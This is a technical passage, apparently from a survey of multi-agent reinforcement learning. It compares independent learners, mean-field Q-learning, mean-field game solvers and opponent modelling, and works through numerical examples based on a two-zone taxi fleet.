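2. The agent stores all its experience in one memory, which discards the oldest entries when it is full. The Q-network learns from this memory.
3. If the agent is following the Q-network, it also offers each situation and chosen action to another memory, which keeps an even sample of the agent's whole history. Once this memory is full, the $n$th item gets a place with probability $M/n$, where $M$ is the memory's size, and replaces a random older one.
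4. The average-policy network learns to predict the actions in that sample.

After training, the agent should use the average-policy network. The Q-network's choices may still be jumping between zones.

If the anticipatory parameter $\eta$ were 0, agents would never play their current best responses, so the sample would stay empty. If it were 1, the others would face those best responses, which change abruptly, instead of the steadier average. Heinrich and Silver used $\eta=0.1$. At that value, if the average policies split the fleet evenly and every Q-network gives South the higher value, 55% of the drivers go South. The share going South therefore stays between 45% and 55% while the average policies stay the same.

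Fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, but this guarantee assumes accurate best responses and averages, which neural networks only approximate. In Heinrich and Silver's experiments on a small two-player poker game, NFSP approached an equilibrium, while standard reinforcement learning methods did not. A taxi fleet is very different from two-player poker, and in the taxi experiments described earlier, NFSP drivers earned less than coordinated ones.

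### Guessing the crowd from one zone

A driver can usually see how busy the current zone is, but not the rest of the city. *Maximum Entropy based Independent Learning in Anonymous Multi-Agent Settings*, by Verma, Varakantham and Lau, uses the principle of maximum entropy to estimate how busy the other zones are. The principle selects the most evenly spread population distribution that fits what an agent has observed. A driver who counts 30 of the city's 1,000 cars in one of 20 zones, and knows nothing else, would assume about 51 cars in each of the others.

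An even spread is a poor assumption if most cars are downtown, but it doesn't require the driver to assume a pattern without evidence. The driver can then update the estimate with further observations.

Many algorithms also use entropy to reward randomness in an agent's own choices. This reward keeps agents exploring and stops small changes in their estimates from causing large changes in behaviour. The main convergence guarantee for independent learners relies on this kind of reward.

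### A guarantee for N separate learners

Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, study $N$ agents who learn during one continuous run. Nobody can reset the run or place agents in chosen states. Their algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed, and each estimates the value $q(x,a)$ of its own actions. Agents wait several steps between updates of this estimate so that the population has time to settle.
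2. All agents change their policies once, at the same time.

For each local state $x$, the new action probabilities are the $u$ that maximises

$$\sum_a u(a)\,q(x,a)+h(u)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\lVert u-\pi(\cdot\mid x)\rVert_2^2$$

over a set of sufficiently random policies. The function $h$ rewards randomness, and the last term penalises large changes. A larger step size $\beta$ makes that penalty weaker.

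A one-step version of the two-zone city shows what $h$ does. Take $h(u)=-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a u(a)^2$, which is highest when both zones are equally likely, and suppose all drivers have the same policy and exact estimates. Each update then multiplies the distance of South's share from one half by

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

With $\beta=3$ and $\lambda=0$, this factor is $-2$, so the imbalance changes sides and doubles each time until the whole fleet is in one zone. With $\lambda=1$, the factor is $-0.5$, so the imbalance halves each time and the fleet settles.

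The drawback is that agents settle at the equilibrium of a game that also rewards randomness. In the flat-pay city, $\lambda=1$ leaves 60% of the drivers in North instead of 80%, and a driver could gain 0.08 in actual pay by always going there. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 cuts this gain to about 0.013, but smaller values of $\lambda$ require smaller steps.

The theorem has five main conditions:

- Rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the population, as well as with the agent's state and action.
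- Under any fixed policy, each step shrinks the difference between two population distributions by at least a fixed factor.
- Agents keep trying every action throughout training.
- An agent can get from any local state to any other within a fixed time, with at least some minimum probability.
- The reward for randomness is strong enough that each exact policy update brings different policies closer together.

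If they hold, every agent's policy ends up within $\varepsilon+O(1/\sqrt N)$ of the equilibrium policy on average, after about $\varepsilon^{-(2+a)}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant $a$ depends on the game and is zero if the game is smooth enough. When a central trainer copies one agent's updates to everyone, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps are enough. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes 4 times as many steps with copying and, if $a=1$, 8 times as many with independent learners.

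Independent learners need more data because their policies diverge. Each agent learns from different random samples, but the theory is based on a comparison with a population that shares one policy. Longer estimation phases keep the differences small. Yardim and colleagues say that the need for extra data may come from their method of proof rather than from independence itself.

The theorem's condition on population distributions is strict enough to exclude a city where staying put always succeeds, because two drivers who stay put in different zones never get any closer to each other. The theorem still shows that independent learning can reach an approximate equilibrium with a limited amount of data, but for a realistic fleet, the designer has to test the result.

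### Stable for the agents, but not an equilibrium

Agents that see only part of the situation can settle on policies that seem best to them but aren't. *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) proves convergence to such a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is close to the best one according to the values that the agent has learned. Agents that meet this standard keep their policies, and the others try new ones. The result covers only long-run behaviour and gives no limit on how much data convergence takes.

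The learned values can mislead a driver who observes only the current zone, not the time or the crowd. For example, arriving at the airport might be worth 10 in the morning, when it is quiet, and 2 in the evening, when it is crowded. The driver is downtown every morning and can either stay there and earn 7 or drive to the airport. If exploration brings the driver to the airport on one morning for every nine evenings, Q-learning values arriving there at $0.1\times10+0.9\times2=2.8$. Staying downtown then looks better, although driving to the airport in the morning would earn 3 more.

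More data wouldn't correct this, because 2.8 is an accurate average. Including the time of day in the driver's observations would correct it, and so would summing what the driver actually earned after each morning trip instead of using the airport's average value.

### Copying a better-scoring neighbour

*Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2026) compares independent learners with two alternatives. In the "central-agent" version, the other agents copy updates from one arbitrary agent. In the networked version, all agents learn separately and then exchange policies with nearby agents.

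All three versions use a Q-network and learn from one continuous run. After each round of training, networked agents use their new policies for a number of steps and add up their discounted rewards. Agent $j$ broadcasts this score, $\sigma_j$, along with its network's parameters. Each agent within range then adopts one of the policies it has received, or keeps its own, choosing $j$'s policy with probability

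$$\frac{e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma_k/\tau}}$$

where the sum includes the agent's own score. With scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 and $\tau=0.1$, the best policy is chosen 95% of the time. With $\tau=1$, this falls to 43%.

Most of the tasks reward coordination on a grid. In "target agreement", agents earn more when more of them gather at the same target. In "cluster", they earn more by gathering anywhere, so they have to settle on a place. In one of two harder tasks, agents avoid a shark while staying in a shoal, and in the other they push an object to the edge of the grid. For these two tasks, policies also took the population distribution as input, and some runs used local estimates instead of the real distribution. Agents exchanged policies only once per round of training.

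| Task | Independent agents | Copies of one agent | Networked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target agreement, 100 × 100 grid | Hardly improved | Hardly improved | Highest returns |
| Cluster, 100 × 100 grid | Hardly improved | Improved slowly, to a lower level | Highest returns |
| Cluster, 50 × 50 grid | Hardly improved | Below all but the shortest-range networks | Highest returns, except at the shortest ranges |
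| Push object | Below the networked agents | Apparently below the networked agents | Highest returns |
| Evade shark | Below the networked agents | Similar to the networked agents | Similar to copies of one agent |

Exploitability didn't differ significantly between the three versions on the 100 × 100 grids, though Benjamin and Abate doubt that this measure is informative in coordination games. The clear result is that returns were much better with communication.

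They also prove that networked agents can improve faster than copies of one agent. The theorem assumes that all agents have the same policy after the exchange, and that the scores correctly rank the policies by how well each would do if *everyone* used it. Copying an arbitrary agent gives an average policy, while the exchange favours policies with higher scores. If the scores above are also the policies' true values, copying gives 1.23 on average and the exchange gives 1.48 with $\tau=0.1$. The theorem compares one round of updates and doesn't establish whether either version reaches an equilibrium.

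The assumption about ranking suits coordination tasks, where a good policy usually gets better as more agents adopt it. Crowding can reverse this. When 80% of the two-zone fleet is in South, "always go North" scores 0.8 and "always go South" scores 0.2, but if every driver then adopts "always go North", they all earn nothing. Drivers might also prefer not to tell each other about a profitable zone. Benjamin and Abate report that networked agents earned more than independent ones in a task without coordination, so crowding doesn't always make the method fail, but the theorem doesn't explain that result.

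The experiments support choosing between updates before spreading them, but they don't show that central training is worse in general. The central version learned from one agent and never checked whether that agent's update was any good. A central trainer with a simulator could score every agent's policy and copy the best one to all of them, which would give it the same advantage.

### Independent PPO against a centralised critic

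*EU-ETS under attack* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) compares independent and central training for self-interested agents more directly. It simulates investment in Italy's electricity system from 2025 to 2040. Sixteen companies maximise their own profits, and a policymaker tries to reduce costs and emissions. The main experiments use independent PPO to study what happens if gas plants no longer have to include the carbon price in their bids.

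For one market design, Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues repeated the experiment with MAPPO. Each agent kept its own actor and reward, but a shared critic took all agents' observations as input. The researchers trained agents with both methods, with and without the change in carbon pricing, using three random seeds each and the same computing budget.

Independent PPO and MAPPO had similar training curves and led to similar total costs and emissions. With both, removing the carbon price from bids lowered costs slightly and raised emissions substantially. The investments differed more, with more solar power under independent PPO and more offshore wind under MAPPO. The choice between short- and long-duration batteries varied from seed to seed.

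The central critic may have added so little because the companies could already observe prices, the energy mix and other market-wide data. A taxi driver who sees only one zone might benefit more from one. The central critic also needed much more memory as the number of agents grew, which would be a bigger problem with thousands of drivers than with 17 agents.

Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the outcome as an equilibrium because rewards settled at positive values. They don't report how much a company could gain by retraining against the others, and rewards were still varying somewhat at the end. The comparison is good evidence that independent PPO can match a centralised critic on market-level results, but it doesn't show that either method found policies that no company could gain by abandoning.

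### When independence is enough

Independent learning is a reasonable choice when there are many agents, each observes what matters for its own earnings, and crowding pushes agents apart without making them overreact. It also helps if policies change slowly compared with how fast agents can estimate their values. Coordination tasks are harder because a single agent gains little from going to a meeting place that nobody else has chosen yet.

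Cycling shows up in a plot of the share of agents in each zone, even when average earnings look steady. In the ticket-inspection game from earlier, inspectors can keep following dodgers from zone to zone while both groups' average payoffs over a full cycle stay near zero. If the cycles persist, smaller steps, less frequent switching or averaging over past policies may help, depending on the game.

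Returns can also drift because the rest of the population is still changing. To test for this, the designer can freeze one agent's policy while the others continue to learn. If that agent's average return keeps rising or falling, its environment hasn't settled. A flat curve is less informative, because agents that hardly learn can also have flat returns, as Benjamin and Abate's independent agents did.

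Identical agents may end up with different policies, which the designer can measure as the average distance between each agent's policy and the fleet's average policy. These differences aren't always a failure. If 500 drivers always go North and 500 always go South, the two groups' policies are as different as possible, but nobody gains by switching. The differences are a problem if an agent could earn noticeably more by using the policy of another agent in the same zone. The designer can test this by giving one agent another's policy, keeping everyone else's fixed, and comparing its earnings under the two policies.

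## Training against the population distribution

An independent driver's earnings change for reasons the driver can't see, mainly because other drivers change where they go. Mean-field methods, which fall into two rather different families, deal with this by making the crowd an explicit part of training. In *mean-field Q-learning* (MF-Q), each agent's value estimate takes the average action of its neighbours as an extra input, and all the agents learn together. A *mean-field game solver* searches for a policy that is a best response to the population distribution produced when everyone uses it, and usually trains a single representative agent.

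### Mean-field Q-learning

A value estimate that takes every agent's action as input becomes unmanageable in a large fleet. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shrink it by assuming that an agent's value is an average over separate interactions with each of its $n$ neighbours:

$$Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=\frac1n\sum_{k}Q_i(s,a_i,a_k)$$

They write each action as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen action. The neighbours' average action, $\bar a_i$, is then the share of them taking each action. Setting $a_k=\bar a_i+\delta_k$ and expanding around $\bar a_i$ gives

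$$\frac1n\sum_k Q_i(s,a_i,a_k)=Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)+\nabla Q_i\cdot\frac1n\sum_k\delta_k+\frac1{2n}\sum_k R_k$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. Each remainder $R_k$ lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, where $M$ limits how fast the slope of $Q_i$ can change, and Yang and colleagues argue that the remainders of similar neighbours tend to cancel. That leaves $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$, which has the same number of inputs however large the fleet is.

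Suppose a driver in the two-zone city goes South, and so do three of the driver's four neighbours. If a neighbour in the same zone counts as 0 and a neighbour in the other zone as 1, the average over pairs is 0.25, which is also 1 minus the share of neighbours in South. With a finite list of actions, the expansion can always be made exact in this way, by interpolating $Q_i$ linearly between the actions. The restriction therefore comes from the pairwise assumption. An average over pairs is linear in the shares, so the assumption rules out payoffs that are not, such as those with North's parking limit. A neural network with $\bar a_i$ as an input can still learn nonlinear payoffs, so the algorithm is more general than its derivation.

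After each step, the agent updates its estimate with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)+\alpha\big(r_i+\gamma v_i(s')\big)$$

Here $v_i(s')$ is the average of $Q_i$ in the next situation, over the agent's own policy and its neighbours' likely actions. The policy favours actions with higher values:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s,\bar a_i)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_i(s,a,\bar a_i)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_i(s,a',\bar a_i)}}$$

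A larger $\beta$ makes the agent greedier. Yang and colleagues print a minus sign before $\beta$, which would favour the worst actions, but *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the formula with a plus. Since each agent's choice depends on its neighbours' choices, the agents start from the previous average action, choose, recompute the average and repeat.

*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the average action omits the distribution of local states. If half of a driver's neighbours choose "stay", whether North or South will be crowded depends on which zone those neighbours are in. The situation $s$ could carry this information, but it would have to include at least the number of drivers in every zone.

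### Objections to the convergence proof

Yang and colleagues prove that the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. They make three main assumptions:

- Agents keep trying every action in every situation, and rewards are bounded.
- The agents' policies become fully greedy in the long run.
- At every point in training, the current values define a one-step game with a special kind of equilibrium. Either every agent gets its best possible outcome, or the equilibrium is a *saddle point*, where no agent gains by deviating and no agent loses if the others deviate.

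The flat-pay city doesn't meet the last condition. Everyone earns 0.2 at its equilibrium, but a driver in North would earn nearly 1 if all the others went South and nothing if all the others went North. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong and report that in practice learning seemed to converge without it.

A less obvious problem is that the proof also needs the repeated recalculation of the average action to settle. By the formula above, this requires a small enough $\beta$, whereas greedy policies require a large one. In the two-zone city, suppose that every driver has exact values and that a share $\bar a$ of the fleet went South last time. The next share is

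$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(2\bar a-1)}}$$

The share settles at an even split if $\beta<2$. With $\beta=10$, a share of 0.8 leads to 0.002 and then to almost 1, so the fleet keeps changing zones. Drivers who know the last average action can still overreact to it together.

### Tests of mean-field Q-learning

The test that most resembles congestion has up to 1,000 traffic controllers, each sending between 0 and 9 vehicles onto a main road. They share one objective, which drops when the total number of vehicles is far from a target of about 400. With 100 controllers, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000, MF-Q and its actor-critic version, MF-AC, learned a good allocation, while independent Q-learning and a version of MADDPG for discrete actions failed to learn.

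In a battle between two armies of 64 agents, MF-Q beat independent Q-learning by a wide margin. But independent Q-learning beat MF-AC, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the information about neighbours. MF-Q was also tested on the Ising model, a grid of magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. It reproduced the model's behaviour, including the temperature at which the alignment breaks down.

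Yang and colleagues trained a shared critic centrally, so they don't compare two fully decentralised methods. They also didn't test whether an agent could gain by deviating. In the traffic task, the agents' interests coincide anyway. In Verma and Varakantham's taxi experiments, where the drivers' interests differ, MF-Q drivers earned less than coordinated ones.

### Solve, roll out, repeat

Mean-field game solvers alternate between training one agent against a fixed population distribution and working out the distribution that results. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), this is now the standard method for very large populations because it runs an unmodified single-agent algorithm inside an outer loop.

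In a city with a rush hour, the distribution changes during the day. Laurière and colleagues' survey calls such games *evolutive*, in contrast to *stationary* games, where individual agents move but the distribution stays the same. The solver then works with a whole sequence of distributions, $\mu=(\mu_0,\dots,\mu_H)$, and the policy takes the time as an input along with the zone. Starting from a known $\mu_0$, each distribution follows from the last:

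$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_{x,a}\mu_t(x)\,\pi_t(a\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t)$$

*Fixed-point iteration* is the plainest solver. It responds only to the latest distribution, so in the two-zone city the whole fleet keeps changing zones.

*Fictitious play* computes a best response to the average of all past distributions. If the initial share in South is 0.8, the best response is to go North, which produces a South share of 0 and lowers the average to 0.4. South is now emptier, so the next best response is to go South, which produces a share of 1 and raises the average to $(0.8+0+1)/3=0.6$. After $k$ rounds, the average is $0.5+0.3/k$ if $k$ is odd and $0.5-0.2/k$ if $k$ is even, so exploitability stays below 0.01 from the 30th round on.

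As with NFSP, the drivers have to use the average policy instead of the latest best response. In a game with several steps, the average also needs the right weights. Suppose that one past policy brought 90% of the fleet to the airport by noon and had everyone wait there, while another brought 10% and had everyone leave. Of all these arrivals, 90% waited, so the average policy should wait with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. In general, if $d_t^j(x,a)$ is the share of the fleet in zone $x$ taking action $a$ under past policy $j$, the average policy is

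$$\bar\pi_t(a\mid x)=\frac{\sum_j d_t^j(x,a)}{\sum_j\sum_{a'}d_t^j(x,a')}$$

The mixed population exactly reproduces the average distribution if the crowd doesn't affect how agents move. Otherwise, it may move differently from the populations that were averaged.

### Online mirror descent

Fictitious play needs a new best response in every round, and in a large simulator each one is a training run. *Online mirror descent* only evaluates the current policy. Let $Q^k$ be the value of each action if the agent follows $\pi^k$ afterwards and the population follows $\pi^k$ throughout. The solver keeps a running sum of these values and turns it into probabilities:

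$$\bar q^{\,k+1}=\bar q^{\,k}+\frac1\tau Q^k,\qquad \pi^{k+1}(a\mid x)\propto e^{\bar q^{\,k+1}(x,a)}$$

In the two-zone city, the log-odds of going South change by $(1-2x)/\tau$ in each round, where $x$ is the current share in the South. With $\tau=1$ and a starting share of 0.8, the log-odds fall from $\ln 4=1.386$ to 0.786 in the first round, which lowers the share to 0.69.

| Round | Fixed-point iteration | Fictitious play | Mirror descent, $\tau=1$ |
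|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Near the even split, mirror descent now halves the remaining distance in every round, while fictitious play slows down because each new round counts for less in the average. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) lists this constant update rate as one of the method's advantages. But if $\tau$ is below 0.25, the step is too large, and the fleet overshoots by more each time and doesn't settle.

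Fictitious play has convergence proofs for monotone and potential games, and mirror descent has one for monotone games. The mirror descent proof assumes continuous time, which amounts to infinitely small steps.

A third approach treats the search for an equilibrium as an optimisation problem. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* builds it from the linear-programming view of single-agent problems. Hold the distribution fixed, and let $V^*_t(x)$ be the highest value available from zone $x$ and $Q^*_t(x,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Exploitability is then

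$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\sum_t\sum_{x,a}d_t(x,a)\,\big(V^*_t(x)-Q^*_t(x,a)\big)$$

This multiplies the share of agents making each choice by the reward they lose by making it, and adds the results. For the original split in the two-zone city, it gives $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0=0.48$, as before. If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, an optimiser can reduce the sum towards zero directly, though it may get stuck before reaching it.

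### The Munchausen term

Averaging and summing are easy with tables but harder with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally produce the average of their policies. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) solved this problem for both methods in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*.

D-AFP, a version of fictitious play, trains an average-policy network as NFSP does, using a store of samples that grows with every round.

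Their version of mirror descent, D-MOMD, needs no such store. It relies on the fact that the mirror descent update is also the solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a\pi(a)\,Q^k(x,a)-\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^k(a\mid x)}$$

where the last term penalises moving away from the old policy. Splitting the logarithm turns this into

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a\pi(a)\,\big[Q^k(x,a)+\tau\ln\pi^k(a\mid x)\big]-\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

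The solution is proportional to $e^{\tilde Q(x,a)/\tau}$, where $\tilde Q$ is the expression in square brackets. The added logarithm is the *Munchausen term*. It works because the old policy's logarithm already contains the sum of all earlier Q-values, up to a constant. So one network can learn $\tilde Q$ without anyone adding networks together. Its target is

$$r+\tau\ln\pi^k(a\mid x)+\sum_{a'}\pi^k(a'\mid x')\big[\tilde Q(x',a')-\tau\ln\pi^k(a'\mid x')\big]$$

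The last logarithm removes the next step's Munchausen term, which would otherwise build up over time.

In the two-zone city with $\tau=1$, $\tilde Q$ is $0.2+\ln0.8=-0.023$ for South and $0.8+\ln0.2=-0.809$ for North. The difference is 0.786, so the new share in South is 0.69, as in the table.

As training goes on, the probability of a bad action approaches zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity, which causes numerical errors. Laurière and colleagues therefore multiply the first logarithm in the target by a number $\alpha$ slightly below 1. This is equivalent to running mirror descent on a game that also rewards randomness, with weight $(1-\alpha)\tau$.

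### What entropy regularisation buys

Some solvers, including the algorithm in *Policy Mirror Ascent*, reward randomness so that a small change in crowding doesn't send the whole fleet elsewhere. *Entropy regularisation* adds $-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\ln\pi(a\mid x)$ to an agent's reward at each step, where the weight $\lambda$ is called the temperature. In a one-step game, the best response then has probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(x,a)/\lambda}$.

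Cui and Koeppl prove that fixed-point iteration converges if the temperature is high enough, and that the result is close to a true equilibrium if the temperature is low enough and the population is large. Nothing guarantees that a single temperature will satisfy both requirements. In the flat-pay city, the share $y$ of drivers in North settles where $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\frac{0.8-y}{\lambda}$:

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Share in North (true equilibrium: 0.80) | Gain from always going North | Fixed-point iteration |
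|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.106 | Converges |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.054 | Converges slowly |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.026 | Cycles |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.003 | Cycles |

At the lowest temperature in the table that still works, a driver can gain 0.054 by deviating, when the equilibrium pay is only 0.2.

Cui and Koeppl reduce this bias by penalising distance from a *prior* policy instead of rewarding randomness, and they use each solution as the next prior. With $\lambda=0.25$, the share in North rises from 0.65 to 0.72 and then 0.75, and continues towards 0.8. The procedure resembles mirror descent, which also penalises distance from the previous policy and so doesn't shift the equilibrium.

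A designer may also want the bias, because real drivers misjudge their options. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) studies *quantal response equilibria*, where agents see each action's value with random error and choose the action that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form as above. At very high temperatures these equilibria become uniformly random, and as the temperature approaches zero they approach a Nash equilibrium.

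In between, the concepts differ once a game has several steps, because an entropy-regularised agent also counts the future reward for randomness. With $\lambda=0.5$, it values a zone with two onward routes worth 1 each at $1+0.5\ln2\approx1.35$, and a zone with only one such route at 1. A quantal response agent values both zones at 1 because it counts only the payoffs. A designer who uses entropy regularisation only to stabilise training should therefore check whether drivers now favour zones with more onward routes.

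### What the simulator has to do

*Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2019) assumes a population simulator that takes a local state, a policy and any population distribution, and returns the agent's next state, its reward and the next distribution. Real traffic can't provide these results for an arbitrary distribution. In the third round of fictitious play above, the trainer needs to know the reward for South when 60% of the fleet is there, but past best responses only produced 0% or 100%.

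The solver also needs a central learner that can keep the population's behaviour fixed while it computes a response. In evolutive games, the learner has to reset the population to the same starting distribution for every episode.

An ordinary fleet simulator can meet these requirements if the trainer controls all the drivers. For fictitious play, the trainer can make every driver but one follow the average policy and train the remaining driver against them. *A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games* (2020) similarly adapts its solvers to a game with $N$ agents, which it calls a weak simulator. Mirror descent requires the least from the simulator because it evaluates the current policy against the distribution that policy produces. The independent learners in *Policy Mirror Ascent* make similar updates during one continuous run, without resets or control over the distribution.

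Mean-field game solvers are therefore often a form of centralised training, even without a centralised critic. The trainer uses the distribution of the whole population, while the trained policy uses only the driver's zone and the time. Those two inputs are enough in an infinite population because the policy and the starting distribution determine all later distributions, so a driver would learn nothing new by observing them. They are not enough if the starting distribution is unknown or if a shock such as rain affects everyone at once. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent* extends D-MOMD's approach to these cases with policies that also take the distribution as input.

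Some games need no learned solver. In *MEMOA* (Yang, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026), agents make repeated predictions and are penalised quadratically for errors and for straying from the group's average. Each agent's policy has an explicit formula that depends on its own prediction and the expected average. Computing this policy doesn't get harder as agents join, whereas solving the finite game exactly requires inverting a matrix that grows with the number of agents, $N$.

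### Deep solvers from 2022 to 2025

Laurière and colleagues showed in 2022 that deep networks could reach low exploitability in games with evolving distributions. On five games, they compared D-AFP and D-MOMD with deep versions of fixed-point iteration, policy iteration (which greedily improves the current policy) and Cui and Koeppl's Boltzmann iteration.

| Game | Local states | Steps |
|---|---|---|
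| Epidemic with optional social distancing | 2 | 50 |
| Staying close to the population's average position | 100 | 10 |
| Spreading out through four rooms | 10 × 10 grid | 40 |
| Reaching a target in a congested maze | 20 × 20 grid | 100 |
| Three populations chasing each other | 5 × 5 grid | 10 |

D-MOMD reached the lowest exploitability in all five games. Only D-MOMD and D-AFP made progress in the epidemic game, which is particularly relevant to ride-hailing because the population affects how agents move in both. The games were small enough for Laurière and colleagues to compute best responses exactly, so the exploitability figures are reliable. However, the curves show each method's best run after a search over settings, so a designer who can try fewer settings may do worse.

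These games all have a finite list of positions. In continuous space, it is much harder to say how crowded a place is, because no two agents stand at exactly the same point. A common workaround spreads each agent out into a small bell curve and adds up the curves, but this changes the game slightly. Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, train a network to represent the density itself. Their method, DEDA-FP, repeats three steps:

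1. A standard deep learning algorithm finds a best response to a population that follows the average policy.
2. A policy network learns to imitate the mixture of all best responses so far, as in D-AFP.
3. A *normalising flow* learns the population's distribution at each time. It starts from a simple distribution and learns a reversible way to stretch and bend it into the right shape. Stretching an area to twice its size halves the density there, so the network can calculate the density at any point as well as draw samples.

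Magnino and colleagues tested it on a continuous beach with a bar, a game about moving to a target while staying near the group, and a continuous version of the four rooms. Exploitability ended up about as low as with two simpler versions that lack the flow. However, the flow generated 5,000 sample paths more than ten times faster and gave smoother distributions in the two games where local density matters. They could only estimate the best responses in this model-free setting, so the exploitability figures are less certain than those from 2022.

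They also prove a bound on exploitability after $k$ rounds:

$$C_0e_0+\frac1k\sum_{i=2}^{k}\Big[i\,\epsilon^{\text{br}}_i+C_1\big(\epsilon^{\text{avg}}_i+\epsilon^{\text{flow}}_i\big)+\frac{C_2}{i-1}\Big]$$

The three $\epsilon$ terms are the errors in the best response, the average policy and the flow in round $i$, and $e_0$ is the flow's initial error. Because the best-response error is multiplied by $i$, the bound gets worse with more rounds unless that error keeps shrinking. A constant error of 0.01 would contribute about 0.5 after 100 rounds. The experiments didn't show exploitability growing like this, so the bound is probably pessimistic, but it doesn't guarantee convergence for a learner whose best-response error stays constant.

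### Both families against independent learners

None of these deep-learning experiments included independent learners, but Guo and colleagues compared such learners with both mean-field families in a repeated advertising auction. Each advertiser has a limited budget and chooses a bid without knowing how much a click will be worth. The winner pays the second-highest bid.

The GMF-Q solver is a form of fixed-point iteration. In each round, it runs Q-learning with the population distribution held fixed and converts the resulting Q-values into softmax action probabilities, with a temperature of 0.25. It then rounds the new population distribution to the nearest point on a finite grid. The proof requires a minimum gap between the values of the best and next-best actions. This gap can be arbitrarily small across all possible distributions, but restricting them to a finite grid gives it a positive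 minimum.

GMF-Q settled after about ten rounds, while a version that always took the best action kept fluctuating, even with 10,000 Q-learning steps per round. The convergence theorem assumes that exact best responses change gradually with the population distribution. Cui and Koeppl showed that this cannot hold in finite games unless the best responses always produce the same distribution. The theorem therefore covers few games, and the experiment is better evidence that GMF-Q, the smoothed version, works.

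To compare the methods, Guo and colleagues calculated how much an agent could gain by switching to a best response, roughly as a fraction of what the best response would earn, and averaged this over agents and situations. With 20 advertisers, the results were:

| Method | Average relative gain from deviating |
|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.220 |
| MF-Q | 0.101 |
| GMF-Q | 0.065 |

As the number of advertisers grew, GMF-Q's error fell, while the errors of MF-Q and independent learning rose significantly. The theory predicts a falling error for a solver that assumes an infinite population.

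This comparison directly measures the incentive to deviate, and it favours the mean-field game solver when a good simulator is available. But GMF-Q could query that simulator with any distribution, while the other methods are designed to learn from the agents' own interactions, so the extra information may explain some of its advantage. The independent learners were basic Q-learners, without the slow policy changes that help independent PPO. The auction also has no zones or travel, since everyone competes for the same slot, so the gaps between methods could be quite different in a taxi fleet.

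## Modelling the other agents, and when it pays

Opponent modelling, the last of the four approaches, can help an agent predict what a rival will do or shape what the rival learns. A driver at a taxi rank might predict whether a rival will take the airport run, and then choose the best reply. Or the driver might keep competing for airport runs to teach the rival to give up on them.

### Beliefs about other agents

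An agent that plans alone without seeing the whole situation faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It keeps a probability for each possible situation, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected value. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains, if there are other agents, their future actions depend on what they have seen, so the agent also needs beliefs about their histories, and their beliefs about its history matter too.

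Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add these beliefs to the planning problem. In their *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), the agent keeps a probability for each pair $(s,m)$, where $s$ is the physical situation and $m$ is a model of the other agent. A model can be a simple rule, such as a fixed probability for each action, or a description of a rational agent with its own beliefs and preferences. After acting and observing the result, the agent updates its beliefs in four steps:

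1. It uses each model to work out how likely each of the other agent's actions was.
2. It works out how the situation would have changed after each action.
3. It raises the probability of the pairs that make the observation likely.
4. It updates the models, because the other agent has also observed something.

Suppose a driver considers two models of a rival equally likely. Under one, the rival goes to the airport 90% of the time, and under the other 20%. The driver then sees the rival leave for the airport, but such sightings are correct only 80% of the time, whichever way the rival goes. The probability of this sighting is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$ under the first model and 0.32 under the second. The driver's belief in the first model rises to $0.74/1.06=0.70$, and the predicted chance that the rival goes to the airport next time rises from 55% to 69%.

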